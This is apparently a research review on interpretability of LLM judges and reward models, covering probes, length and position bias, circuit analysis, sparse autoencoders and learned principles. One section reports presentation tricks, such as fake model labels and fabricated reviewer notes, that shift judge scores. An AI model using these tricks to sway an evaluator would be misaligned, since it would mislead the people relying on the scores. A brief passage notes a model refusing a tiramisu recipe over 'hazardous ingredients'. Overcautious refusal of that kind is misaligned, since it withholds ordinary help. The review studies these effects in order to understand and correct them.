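LLMBar tests whether judges can tell which of two answers follows an instruction. In its adversarial part, the worse answer looks better, for example because it is longer or more polished. The 50 judges compared each pair in both orders, and Mukherjee and Sitaram averaged the two results to cancel any preference for the first or second position. These verdicts matched the human labels 45.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. On the easy part of LLMBar, the same judges had a median accuracy of 89%.

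Averaging the two orders lowered accuracy, which had been 0.483. The judges' preference for a position had made some of their choices more or less random, which partly hid their preference for longer answers.

Mukherjee and Sitaram then trained a probe on each judge's hidden states, using the human labels. On pairs left out of training, the probe had an average accuracy of 0.846. A smaller probe used only one number per layer, the verdict the model would give if that layer were its last (a method called the logit lens). This probe reached 0.758, and for every judge it was more accurate than the judge's own verdict.

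The judges' hidden states contain the distinction that people make, but finding it takes human labels. The logit lens, which needs no training, favoured the wrong answer at every depth on the adversarial pairs, so the judges don't reach the right verdict and then lose it in the last few layers.

### Controls for surface features

The probe could have learned that shorter answers win on this benchmark. Always choosing the shorter answer gives an accuracy of 0.799, higher than the smaller probe's. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore measured nine surface features, including length, position, headers, lists and bold text, and removed their influence from the hidden states before training.

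Regression removes the effect of length from the hidden state. Suppose one entry rises by 2, on average, for every 100 words by which the first answer is longer than the second. If the first answer in a pair is 50 words longer, length alone predicts a value of 1. If the actual value is 1.7, the probe receives only the remaining 0.7.

Removing all nine surface features lowered the probe's accuracy from 0.846 to 0.686, so these features account for almost half of its margin over chance. Most of that is length. On the four benchmarks where the researchers compared the two, removing length alone gave nearly the same accuracy as removing all nine features. As a control, they trained the same probe on shuffled human labels, which gave 0.507. The probe did better than its shuffled control for all 50 judges.

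They also tested a subset of pairs balanced for length, where the probe scored 0.684 and the verdict 0.482. This is probably the fairest comparison, because length helps neither. Regression removes only the linear effects of measured features, so other aspects of style could still contribute to the 0.686.

The probes also did not carry over from one benchmark to another without new labels, and pooling several datasets for training gained only about 3 percentage points on a new dataset. Some of what the probes learned must be specific to each benchmark.

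### Decoding, influence and use

Mukherjee and Sitaram separate three claims that are easy to run together:

- Decodability: a probe can predict human preferences from the hidden states.
- Causal influence: changing a hidden state or a component of the model changes the verdict.
- Causal use: the judge relied on the signal that the probe found when it gave its verdict.

They show that a property can be decoded from the hidden states and that changing it can influence the verdict, but not that the model normally uses it to reach the verdict. This matters because a model computes many things about a text that may never affect its answer. For example, a probe could probably tell which language an answer is in, even if the language made no difference to the score.

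Two results suggest that judges don't necessarily use the information a probe can decode from their hidden states. Across 39 judges, how early in the network an edit could change the verdict had almost no correlation (0.06) with how much the judge gained from a probe. When Maiya and colleagues removed their probe's direction from the hidden states, the verdicts barely changed. It would therefore be wrong to say that a judge "knew" the right answer and reported another.

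### Editing a judge while it runs

To test causal influence, Mukherjee and Sitaram made three kinds of edit to the hidden states of 41 judges during a run and checked whether the verdict changed.

In patching, the researchers ran a judge on a pair of answers, then again with the answers swapped. They copied the hidden state at the point of the verdict from the swapped run into the original run, at a single layer, and let the model finish. If the verdict flips, that layer holds enough information to determine it. At the median, the earliest layer at which most verdicts flipped was 58% of the way through the network. The logit lens did not reveal the final verdict until 91%. In 34 of 39 judges, patching worked at an earlier layer than the lens. These depths are approximate because the researchers tested only ten layers per judge, on 8 to 12 pairs of answers.

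Position bias depends partly on a small number of attention heads, the components that move information from one token to another. Ablating (removing) the heads that ranked highest for this bias reduced it by 33% to 54%, while removing random heads reduced it by about 3%. Removing heads chosen on one benchmark also reduced the bias on others by 51%.

Length bias lies along a direction in the hidden states. When the researchers removed that direction, their measure of the bias went from 0.41 to −0.11, but agreement with the human labels did not improve. Removing the bias is not enough to make the verdict reflect the distinction that the probe can detect.

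Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the hidden states instead of removing the direction. Steering along the bias directions flipped the verdict about 67% of the time.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, found similar directions in judges that score one answer at a time from 1 to 10. They changed how answers were presented but not their content, for instance by putting "GPT-4:" or "GPT-2:" in front of an answer, or by adding a note that 87% of reviewers had found it unhelpful. They estimated the bias directions from the difference between the hidden states for the altered and original versions, using cases where the change had moved the score by about two points or more.

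Adding such a direction to the hidden state for an unaltered answer reproduced the biased score, and subtracting it from the state for an altered answer restored the original score. Random directions of the same size moved the score only about a tenth as much. Xu and colleagues say this shows that the direction is sufficient to control the score, but not that the bias normally arises through it.

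### The surface-confound score

The gap between probe and verdict varies a lot between benchmarks. To predict its size, Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a classifier on only the lengths of the two answers and measured how often it picks the answer people preferred. They call this accuracy the surface-confound score. A score of 0.5 means length carries no information about the label, and a score of 1 means it determines the label. Calculating the score takes a small set of human labels but no access to the model's hidden states.

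The table gives average accuracy over the 50 judges.

| Benchmark | Surface-confound score | Verdict, one order | Verdict, both orders | Logit-lens probe | Hidden-state probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.620 | 0.684 | 0.840 | 0.907 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.483 | 0.456 | 0.758 | 0.846 |
| RewardBench, easy | 0.77 | 0.690 | 0.815 | 0.868 | 0.879 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.626 | 0.697 | 0.739 | 0.756 |
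| Chatbot Arena | 0.59 | 0.566 | 0.616 | 0.623 | 0.631 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.516 | 0.545 | 0.540 | 0.548 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.51 | 0.564 | 0.608 | 0.622 | 0.647 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.551 | 0.582 | 0.563 | 0.555 |

The logit-lens probe's gain over the one-order verdict rises with the surface-confound score, with a Spearman correlation of 0.90. The figures in the table give the same correlation when the gain is measured against the verdict averaged over both orders. The correlation stays between 0.86 and 0.96 when any one benchmark is left out, and scores from one run had a correlation of 0.95 with gains in a second run. The judges' initial accuracy predicted the gain much less well, with a correlation of 0.21.

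Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest using a probe when the score is at least about 0.75, though they derived that threshold from these same eight benchmarks. Below it, showing the judge the answers in both orders and averaging its verdicts does about as well as a probe and needs no labels. On HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences about helpful and harmless answers, the averaged verdict beat both probes.

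The correlation is less informative than it looks, because a probe trained on labels that length predicts can learn length too. Even if the probes had learned nothing else, their gains would probably have been largest where length best predicts the label. Mukherjee and Sitaram calculated the correlation from gains measured without controlling for surface features. On RewardBench 2, the nine surface features alone predicted the human label 98% of the time, and with their influence removed, the probe was only about 9 points better than its shuffled control. The surface-confound score is therefore a reasonable guide to when a probe will improve accuracy on a given benchmark, but a poorer guide to how much of the model's judgement of quality is missing from its verdicts.

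### Scoring one answer against a rubric

The labels in these eight benchmarks are preferences between two answers, so they don't directly test how well a rubric fits a model. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested this on Samiksha and Pariksha, two benchmarks in Indian languages in which people scored single answers against a rubric. They expected the hidden states to offer no advantage, because a judge that sees only one answer can't be biased by the order or relative lengths of two answers.

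The table shows the average Spearman correlation with 80 human scores on each benchmark.

| Source of the score | Samiksha (50 judges) | Pariksha (44 judges) |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's final score | −0.006 | 0.013 |
| Best single layer | −0.005 | 0.003 |
| Probe | 0.017 | −0.053 |

The hidden states gave no advantage, as predicted. But all six correlations are about zero, so the judges' own scores didn't track the human scores either. This result therefore doesn't show that the verdicts already express everything in the hidden states that matters to people. The judges may not have represented what the raters cared about, or the human scores may have been noisy. The test also had only 80 scores, so a correlation would have to reach about 0.22 to differ clearly from zero, and 80 examples are very few for training a probe.

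The reason behind the prediction is also doubtful, because surface features can mislead a judge even when it scores a single answer with no second one to compare. Xu and colleagues found that labels, reviewer counts and small changes in wording shift such scores.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 judges with human raters on two community-built benchmarks, also in Indian languages. On subjective rubrics, the judges agreed with one another as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% to 66% of the agreement between people. On the one rubric with a verifiable answer, most of that gap closed. This suggests a less technical explanation, that the judges share a standard for subjective qualities that differs from the raters'. Training the judges spread out their scores without bringing them closer to the human ones. The study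 compared scores and did not look for the human standard in the hidden states.

On the adversarial part of LLMBar, the hidden states contain much of the distinction that people make, but the verdict departs from it, so a new rubric would not help. The rubric benchmarks are closer to what Siro and colleagues had in mind, and there neither the scores nor the hidden states matched people. Misalignment between the rubrics and the representations could explain that result, but so could too little data. The label-free probe that matched human ratings of English news summaries fairly well is better evidence, and it counts against misalignment.

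### Why LAGER found the opposite

Lai and colleagues reported that LAGER, which reads several of a judge's layers, improves agreement with people when the judge scores one answer at a time. Mukherjee and Sitaram don't see this as a contradiction, partly because LAGER works on single answers and ordinary texts instead of adversarial pairs.

That explains why LAGER differs from the LLMBar experiment, but it doesn't explain the null result, which also came from single answers without adversarial selection. Mukherjee and Sitaram's broader explanation is more useful. They argue that hidden states help when the error arises as the model turns its internal state into an answer. Surface features can cause such errors, and so can poorly calibrated probabilities for the score digits. LAGER works on those probabilities, so it could be correcting their calibration.

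Results from Girrbach and colleagues partly support this. For Qwen3 14B, the probability-weighted score had an average correlation of 0.29 with reference ratings of single answers, compared with 0.48 for a probe on the hidden states, so the probe recovered information that the probabilities had lost. But the model's ordinary written score correlated better than either, at 0.53.

The data may matter as much as the method. LAGER's gains were on FLASK, HelpSteer and BiGGen Bench, which are general collections of rated chatbot answers. The written scores of Girrbach and colleagues' judges, except the small Prometheus model, correlated with the human ratings in FLASK and BiGGen Bench at 0.44 to 0.54. Judges on these datasets already share part of the human standard, so a better combination of layers can bring out more of it. On Samiksha and Pariksha, the correlations started at about zero.

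More recent work also counts against a general null result for ratings. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) trains a small correction on individual people's ratings, computes it from the judge's hidden states and its probabilities for each rating, and applies it at a single layer, leaving the rest of the judge unchanged. The method brought the spread of a judge's ratings closer to that of human ratings. Among the tested methods that leave the judge's parameters unchanged, its scores also correlated most strongly with average human scores. As with the relevance probes, some of the gain may come from learning how people use the scale.

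### One evaluator, several output formats

A verdict can also depart from the hidden states when only the answer format changes. Jha's judge gave the same verdict in two formats on fewer than half of the items. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026), Gemma-3-12B gave a similarity rating of 3 out of 5 to two sentences that both describe a boy jumping into a lake, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar.

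Feldhus and colleagues proposed that a model computes one judgement in a shared part of the network and then converts it into a digit or a word in separate parts. They tested this on five models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. The models judged whether a sentence is grammatical, whether one sentence follows from another, how similar two sentences are, how helpful a chatbot's answer is, and how positive a review is.

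Their method, edge attribution patching, treats the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs, which are blocks that process each token's vector separately. Each edge carries the output of one node into a later one. The procedure is:

1. Take two texts with opposite correct answers, such as a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one, and put them into the same prompt. The two prompts must have the same number of tokens. One is the clean prompt and the other the corrupted prompt.
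2. Run the model on both and record what every node sends out. Also record the expected rating, which is the probability-weighted score from 1 to 5.
3. On the corrupted prompt, compute how fast the expected rating would change with the input to each receiving node. This is the gradient ∇R.
4. Score every edge by how much the expected rating should move if that edge alone carried its clean signal:

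   score = m × (S_clean − S_corrupted) · ∇R

S is the output of the sending node. The sign m is +1 if the clean prompt has the higher rating and −1 if it has the lower one, so that opposite pairs don't cancel out. The edges with the largest scores form the model's circuit for that task.

Suppose a node outputs (2, 1) on the clean prompt and (0.5, 1) on the corrupted one, and the gradient is (0.4, −0.3). The difference is (1.5, 0), so the edge scores 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, meaning that restoring it should raise the expected rating by about 0.6. Mapping the grammar task in Gemma-3-12B requires scoring about 1.46 million edges, far too many to test one at a time. The gradient makes it possible to score them all with one forward pass and one backward pass per pair of prompts.

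Feldhus and colleagues then did the same with a version of each task that asks for a word, such as "Yes" or "No". They call the components that the two circuits share the Latent Evaluator, and those found in only one circuit the Task Formatters. Of the 17 attention heads in the two circuits for the grammar task in Gemma-3-12B, three appeared in both, nine only in the rating circuit and five only in the yes-or-no circuit. The shared components were mostly in the middle and later layers. Circuits for different tasks also usually shared about half or more of their components in this model.

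### How much of the judgement the circuit carries

The scores are estimates, and shortcuts of this sort can mislead. Mukherjee and Sitaram found that a different one, which counts only a component's direct effect on the output, had a correlation of just 0.31 with what happened when they removed the component. Feldhus and colleagues therefore tested their circuits by real patching. They ran the corrupted prompt, restored the highest-scoring edges to their clean values and measured:

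recovery = (patched rating − corrupted rating) ÷ (clean rating − corrupted rating)

If the expected rating is 4.5 on the clean prompt, 1.5 on the corrupted one and 4.2 after patching, the circuit has recovered 2.7 of the 3 points lost, or 90%.

In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 edges recovered nearly all of the difference. Five edges were enough for Gemma-3-27B when it judged how helpful an answer is. Restoring random edges recovered almost nothing. Among the four exceptions, recovery stayed near zero for Gemma-3-12B on helpfulness and on reviews. For Llama-3.1-8B, it rose slowly when the task was judging whether one sentence follows from another, and it peaked at about 40% on reviews.

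The edges in the circuit depend on the method used to find them, though. A variant of the procedure that computes the gradients differently found many of the same components. A third method, which tests edges one by one, shared only 2% to 5% of its edges with either of them. That overlap is above chance, but the individual edges are less reliable than the broader finding of shared components in the later half of the network.

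### Removing the shared evaluator

If the Latent Evaluator is used only for judging, a model should still be able to answer factual questions without it. Feldhus and colleagues tested this by setting the output of its components to zero and giving the model multiple-choice questions. Deleting several blocks from the middle of a network does damage regardless of the blocks' function, so the researchers compared the result with deleting an equally large random set of heads and MLPs. The table shows percent accuracy on clinical knowledge questions.

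| Model | Intact | Latent Evaluator removed | Random set removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78 | 48 | 20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76 | 47 | 22 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 88 | 85 | 63 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 79 | 82 | 80 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 79 | 18 | 56 |

Removing edges from the Latent Evaluator made judgement collapse in the models other than Gemma-3-12B, but usually reduced their factual knowledge less than random deletions did. Feldhus and colleagues call these four models modular. That term is too strong for the two smallest, which lost about 30 points on clinical knowledge. The random deletions may also be a weak baseline, because they can include early blocks that everything else depends on. On Gemma-3-27B, neither deletion harmed factual knowledge, so we can learn little about that model from the comparison.

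In Gemma-3-12B, the Latent Evaluator overlaps with the attention heads the model uses to answer multiple-choice knowledge questions. Removing its three shared heads lowered scores on three sets of these questions by 14 to 18 points, while removing three random heads made no difference. But removing the shared heads had no effect when the model completed factual statements without options to choose from. One explanation is that picking the correct option is a form of judging, and Gemma-3-12B uses the same heads for both.

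### Moving a judgement between formats

Feldhus and colleagues tested more directly whether judging is separate from formatting by moving a judgement from one format to the other. They recorded the Latent Evaluator's activity on a prompt that the model rated 5, then inserted it while the model was answering a yes-or-no prompt that it would normally answer "No". If the Latent Evaluator carries the judgement, the answer should change to "Yes".

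Inserting the judgement changed Qwen2.5-7B's answer at least 99% of the time on four of the five tasks, and 66% of the time on reviews. The model never answered "5", so the output branch had converted the inserted judgement into its own format. The other four models usually kept their answers, changing them at least half the time in only three of 19 model-task combinations. Gemma-3-27B changed its answer 97% of the time for sentence similarity, but at most about 1% of the time for grammar and for whether one sentence follows from another.

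Feldhus and colleagues attribute the failures to the output branches, which they think respond to the inserted pattern only under some conditions, such as when there are few competing labels. They acknowledge that the shared part might instead be specific to a format in those cases. In support of their reading, they found a direction that raises the rating on one task and on others. But the same technique failed when they applied the direction from a yes-or-no prompt to a rating prompt. So the evidence for a judgement independent of format is strong for one model and mixed for the rest.

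A model's internal judgement can also be stable without matching human judgement. Feldhus and colleagues measured how well four scores correlated with the reference labels for similarity, reviews and helpfulness: the written rating, the probability-weighted rating, a probe trained on the labels, and a single direction in the Latent Evaluator found without human labels. The probability-weighted rating had the highest correlation in 10 of the 15 combinations of model and task, and the trained probe had the highest in the other five. On helpfulness, the best correlation for any model was 0.54, and the best for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.32.

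## Putting a model's internal distinctions into words

People's votes and a judge's hidden states both contain distinctions that no rubric mentions. Several methods start from such a distinction and try to describe it in words. The description is usable as a criterion only if it captures the distinction, which can be tested by giving a judge only the description and checking whether it sorts texts the same way.

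Some methods describe the choices people made, using a separate model that turns text into numbers. Only methods that work on the judge itself give direct evidence of how it represents quality.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder splits a vector into a few items from a long list of learned directions, called features. Training repeats four steps over many vectors:

1. For each feature, compute an activation, which is a weighted sum of the vector's numbers.
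2. Keep the K largest activations and set the rest to zero.
3. Multiply the direction of each remaining feature by its activation and add up the results to rebuild the vector.
4. Adjust the weights and directions to make the rebuilt vector closer to the original.

The list of activations is z = TopK(W_enc(x − b)), the rebuilt vector is x̂ = W_dec z + b, and training minimises ‖x − x̂‖². Here x is the original vector, b is a learned constant, W_enc holds the weights and W_dec holds the directions.

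Suppose there are three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the encoder uses the same numbers as weights, b is zero and K is 1. The vector (1.3, 1.6) then has activations of 1.3, 1.6 and 2.06. Because K is 1, only the largest is kept, and the reconstruction is 2.06 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (1.24, 1.65), which is close to the original. Since few features can be active at once, training favours directions that recur across many texts, and people can often name these.

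To name a feature, researchers show a language model the texts that activate the feature most strongly and ask what they have in common. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) describes a common way to check the resulting description, in which a model uses only the description to guess which unseen texts activate the feature. The score is the share of correct guesses.

### Features of preference data

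Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, applied this method to pairs of answers that people had compared. They used an OpenAI model to convert each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the text's meaning, and subtracted one embedding from the other. They trained an autoencoder with 32 features on the differences, with about four active per pair. A positive activation means the first answer has more of the quality that the feature represents, and a negative one means the second does. GPT-5 described each feature based on five pairs with large activations. Finally, they used logistic regression to predict people's choices from the activations and the difference in length.

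They did this for seven datasets:

- LMArena, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which hold preferences between chatbot answers
- PRISM, in which people from many backgrounds discussed values and controversial topics with chatbots
- Community Alignment, in which one model wrote four answers with deliberately different values
- pairs of Reddit comments with different numbers of upvotes
- Tulu 3, a mixture of preference data for training models.

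They removed questions with objectively correct answers, because embeddings probably don't capture correctness, so their results apply to subjective questions.

They measured prediction by AUC, the chance that a predictor scores a random pair whose first answer won above a random pair whose first answer lost. Guessing gives 0.5. Over five of the datasets, the features averaged 0.672, and a reward model, a language model trained to give preferred answers higher scores, averaged 0.766. The features therefore achieved about two thirds of the reward model's gain over guessing, although the share ranged from 30% on HH-RLHF to 93% on LMArena.

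The table shows some of the features, with the change in an answer's predicted win rate when it has the feature, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Feature | Change |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | refuses the user's request | −31 |
| LMArena | uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Community Alignment | emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| HH-RLHF | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
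| Reddit | offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 |

The LMArena result on refusals comes largely from pairs in which one answer refused a harmful request and the other complied. People overwhelmingly chose the unsafe answer. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a reward model on the edited data. The model's accuracy on the safety questions in RewardBench 2 was 46.2%, compared with 8.9% when trained on the original labels and 25% for guessing.

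The sustainability result shows that an accurate description of how answers differ can still mislead readers about why people preferred one. Three quarters of the Community Alignment raters described themselves as centrist or left-leaning, so hostility to environmentalism probably doesn't explain why raters disliked the sustainability advice. The examples suggest that they disliked it because it had nothing to do with the question.

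As a test of each description, GPT-5 mini chose which answer in each of 300 pairs fitted it better. Its choices had an average correlation of 0.33 with the feature's activations, so the descriptions capture only a modest part of the distinction. On average, 19.6 of the 32 descriptions per dataset passed a significance test, but with 300 pairs a correlation of about 0.18 is enough to pass. The logistic regression used the activations rather than the descriptions, so a judge given only the descriptions would probably predict people's choices less well.

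Some raters in Community Alignment explained their choices in writing. In 60.4% of 5,000 cases, the explanation matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3% for four random inactive ones. This is better evidence that the descriptions capture something raters cared about, but a language model judged the matches.

All these features come from the embeddings of an OpenAI model that was not judging anything. They show what separates answers and which differences people reward, but not how a judge represents quality.

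### Features inside a reward model

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built the features into the judge. They trained an autoencoder on the hidden states halfway through a Llama 3 model, removed all the later layers and calculated the reward directly from the activations:

reward = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_M w_M

They then trained the weights w and the layers below the autoencoder on preference data. Each feature's contribution to the score is known exactly, whereas a direction found by the probes could match human preferences without affecting the verdict. The larger version, SARM-4B, scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, compared with 72.3 for GPT-4.1 and 68.4 for a version with random weights in place of the trained autoencoder.

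GPT-4o's names for the features are less convincing than the arithmetic. It described one feature with a positive weight as "ethical considerations", but one of the three texts shown for that feature is "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." The texts for a feature it described as derogatory content include a joke about nationalities in a bar and advice on living frugally under an alias. In both cases GPT-4o reported no clear deviations from the pattern.

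Zhang, Shi and colleagues also multiplied the weight of the feature most associated with safety by a constant. Rewards for the preferred answers to safety questions rose, and other rewards barely changed. Because the reward is a weighted sum, changing the weight had to change the reward wherever the feature was active. The experiment does show that the feature is mostly active on safe answers, but a feature that detected the stock phrases of polite refusals could produce the same result.

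Researchers can also analyse an existing reward model without rebuilding it. The last step of most reward models multiplies the final hidden state h by a list of weights w. An autoencoder rebuilds h as a sum of features, so a feature with activation z and direction d contributes z × (w · d) to the reward. With weights of (0.5, −1), the vector in the earlier example has a reward of −0.95, and its one active feature contributes −1.03. The remaining 0.08 comes from the part of the vector that the autoencoder failed to rebuild.

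*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for this analysis, warns that even the full set of features leaves a small part of the variation in reward unexplained. *IR³* (2026) reduces this unexplained part by training the autoencoder to be especially accurate along the direction that determines the reward. *SAFER* (2025) uses features to find what a reward model treats as safe. *SteerRM* (2026) compares answers that differ only in format or style, finds the features that respond to the difference, and suppresses them during scoring.

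Some features seem to concern quality. *SparseRM* (2025) examines Gemma 2 9B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Four of the ten most prominent features have descriptions related to whether a statement is correct, such as "WRONG, untrue remarks".

A feature can have a sensible name and still separate good texts from bad for another reason. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, trained an autoencoder on Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states for 1,000 highly rewarded solutions to reasoning problems and 1,000 poorly rewarded ones. A selected set of features separated the two groups cleanly, and the researchers could name two of them, one of which was active on symbolic mathematics. But the features mostly tracked whether the solution was complete. The final answer was in a box in 99% of the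 good solutions and only 69% of the bad ones, and a classifier that only counted words and phrases reached an AUC of 0.83.

An autoencoder trained on ordinary text did not separate the groups at all. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the clean separation came from fitting and selecting features on the same data. Their study is small, but it shows why researchers should check a description against surface features as well as check its wording. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses a related check for features that change when someone rewords an answer without changing its meaning.

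### Principles inferred from preferences

A language model can also propose criteria directly from examples of people's choices. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a model gives feedback based on it. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, reversed the process:

1. Show a model two answers and the one that people preferred, and ask for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
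2. Group similar principles and keep one from each group.
3. Have a model apply every principle to every pair, voting for either answer or marking the principle as not relevant.
4. Discard principles that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs, rank the rest by correct votes minus incorrect ones, and keep the best few.
5. Give a model only this list and count how many of the original labels it reproduces.

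The last step tests whether the written principles are enough, but a judge that already shares people's preferences would pass with any list of principles. On AlpacaEval, a set of instructions with human preferences, GPT-4o did about as well without the principles as with them. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed all the labels, ran the procedure again and tested the new principles on 65 unseen pairs. This is close to the reversed-rubric test, which would show whether a judge follows the wording. GPT-4o matched 27% of the reversed labels without the new principles and 66% with them.

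A judge that matches 27% of the reversed labels matches 73% of the originals, so if it had completely reversed its standard, it would have scored 73% on the reversed labels. GPT-4o got most of the way to that score with a short list of principles, while GPT-3.5 Turbo did no better than chance with the same list. In a larger test with 324 unseen pairs, the principles raised GPT-4o's agreement from 34% to 61%.

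A list of principles that reproduces raters' labels may not match their reasons. Findeis and colleagues point out that several lists can fit the same data equally well and that their method can't show which principles people used.

*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) identifies a further gap: a list of principles doesn't specify how to combine them. Suppose two principles favour answer A and a third, more accurate one favours B. A majority vote chooses A, while a rule that follows the most accurate relevant principle chooses B. The paper compares such rules with a language model given the whole list, across six models and three datasets. It also tests a refined procedure, ICAI+, which discards weak principles early and rewrites mediocre ones using examples of where they succeed and fail. The table shows the share of held-out labels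 each method reproduced.

| How the list becomes a verdict | Original principles | ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|
| Language model given the whole list | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote | 60.7% | 64.6% |
| Most accurate relevant principle | 60.1% | 62.5% |
| Decision tree | 58.0% | 62.3% |

With the original principles, the language model and the majority vote agreed on only 73% of pairs. Clifford and colleagues think the model filled gaps in the principles with its own preferences, so some of its accuracy came from the model rather than the principles. Better principles helped the simple rules most and raised agreement to 78%. On the other 22% of pairs, the verdict still depended on which method applied the principles.

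Several models also applied the same principles one at a time. When two models agreed that a principle was relevant, they chose the same answer about 72% of the time. The same model run twice gave the same answer about 80% of the time. So most of the disagreement between models is run-to-run inconsistency, and the remaining eight percentage points or so probably reflect real differences in interpretation.

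These lists are right 65% of the time, against 50% for guessing, so they leave much unexplained. But the labels are noisy. On Community Alignment, a different dataset, the best reward model in Movva and colleagues' study was right only 68.7% of the time, so 65% may be closer to the highest achievable accuracy than it looks.

Movva and colleagues also compared the two approaches on five datasets, taking ten features or principles per dataset from each. Of the 50 autoencoder features, 43 significantly predicted people's choices, compared with 28 of the 50 principles from Inverse Constitutional AI. The principles were broader and missed the LMArena preference for unsafe answers. Part of the difference may come from measurement, since a language model had to score each principle from its wording.

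### New words for model concepts

If existing words don't fit a model's concept, researchers can give the concept a new one. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, proposed adding a token to a model's vocabulary and training only its embedding, the vector that represents the token at the model's input. The procedure is:

1. Collect prompts with two answers each, one that shows the concept and one that doesn't.
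2. Add a phrase with the new token to each prompt, such as "Give me a ___ answer".
3. Adjust the token's embedding to make the first answer more probable, and leave every other parameter unchanged.

A simple version of step 3 minimises −log p(y | x), where x is the prompt with the new token and y is the answer that shows the concept. TED, the thesaurus method, computes one gradient of this kind for an existing word, whereas this training follows the gradient for many steps. The training worked better when the loss also compared the two answers.

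In the experiment most relevant to quality, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim tried to name a model's own idea of a good answer. They had Gemma write several answers to each question and score them all, then trained a token, written good_m, on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. When asked for "extremely good_m" answers, Gemma wrote ones that it later scored at 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good_m" answers. For a tiramisu recipe, the "extremely good_m" answer was effusive, while the "extremely not good_m" answer was a refusal that warned about hazardous ingredients. Gemma's lowest-scoring answers were often refusals. The token captured some of what Gemma scores highly, but both extremes are easy to describe in ordinary English.

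Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, went on to ask a model what its new tokens meant. They trained tokens for seven concepts in Gemma 3 4B, then asked for synonyms or had the model complete sentences such as "___ responses are characterized by". Gemini condensed the answers to 12 such questions into one description. To test it, they put the description into the prompt in place of the token and measured:

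share of gap closed = (score with description − score without) ÷ (score of training answers − score without)

For example, Gemma's answers averaged 42.9 sentences without any instruction, and the training answers for a one-sentence concept averaged 1.2. A word that lowers Gemma's average to 15.8 closes 65% of that gap.

| Concept | New token | Long description | First synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
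| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 17% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 13% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 2% |
| Average of all seven | 92% | 83% | 25% |

Long descriptions usually worked nearly as well as the token, and single words mostly failed. An inaccurate description can do well on this test. The description for wrong answers included instructions to reply with random words or strings of characters. Such replies are wrong, but the training answers were probably ordinary mistakes, since they came from a strong model asked to be incorrect. A stricter test would check whether a judge given the description can distinguish the training answers from answers that are wrong in other ways.

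### Do models have concepts of quality that people lack?

The word "lack" closed 65% of the gap. Gemma had listed it as a synonym for the one-sentence token, and asking Gemini 2.5 Flash for "a lack answer" cut the median length of its answers from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms, since few people would take "lack" to mean "brief". Both models come from Google, so the link may not extend to other companies' models. The concept is familiar to people and only the word is unexpected, as with the word pairs that TED found.

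The better evidence for unfamiliar concepts comes from outside language. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim cite earlier work that extracted new chess concepts from AlphaZero, a superhuman chess program, and taught them to four top grandmasters. This shows that a machine can have useful concepts that experts lack, and that experts can learn them. However, researchers can check whether an unfamiliar chess concept is useful because chess has a clear winner, and they have no such check for an unfamiliar idea of good prose.

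The closest example for language models is a token that Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues trained on answers that Gemini rated as more probable than a reference answer. Gemma produced such answers 67% of the time with the token and 28% of the time when the prompt contained five examples instead. The token conveyed something to this small model that the examples did not. But more probable answers are not necessarily better, and 63% of the answers written with the token were also short, so the word "short" describes part of the concept.

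The opposing view is that existing words are sufficient if the description is long enough. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim largely accept this, but they object that long descriptions are cumbersome and hard to combine with other words, just as it would be tiresome to describe a house every time instead of saying "house". They also argue that familiar labels encourage researchers to assume that a model's idea of "sentiment" or "safety" is the same as theirs. Much of the disagreement is therefore about convenience and caution. They assume that humans and machines have different concepts, and their experiments don't test this.

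The 83% average for long descriptions favours the sufficiency view, but people had already chosen and named the seven concepts. Movva and colleagues' features missed a third of the reward models' signal. They suggest that some of this third depends on whether an answer is correct for its particular prompt, which their features could not capture, so the gap may not be evidence of qualities that have no name.

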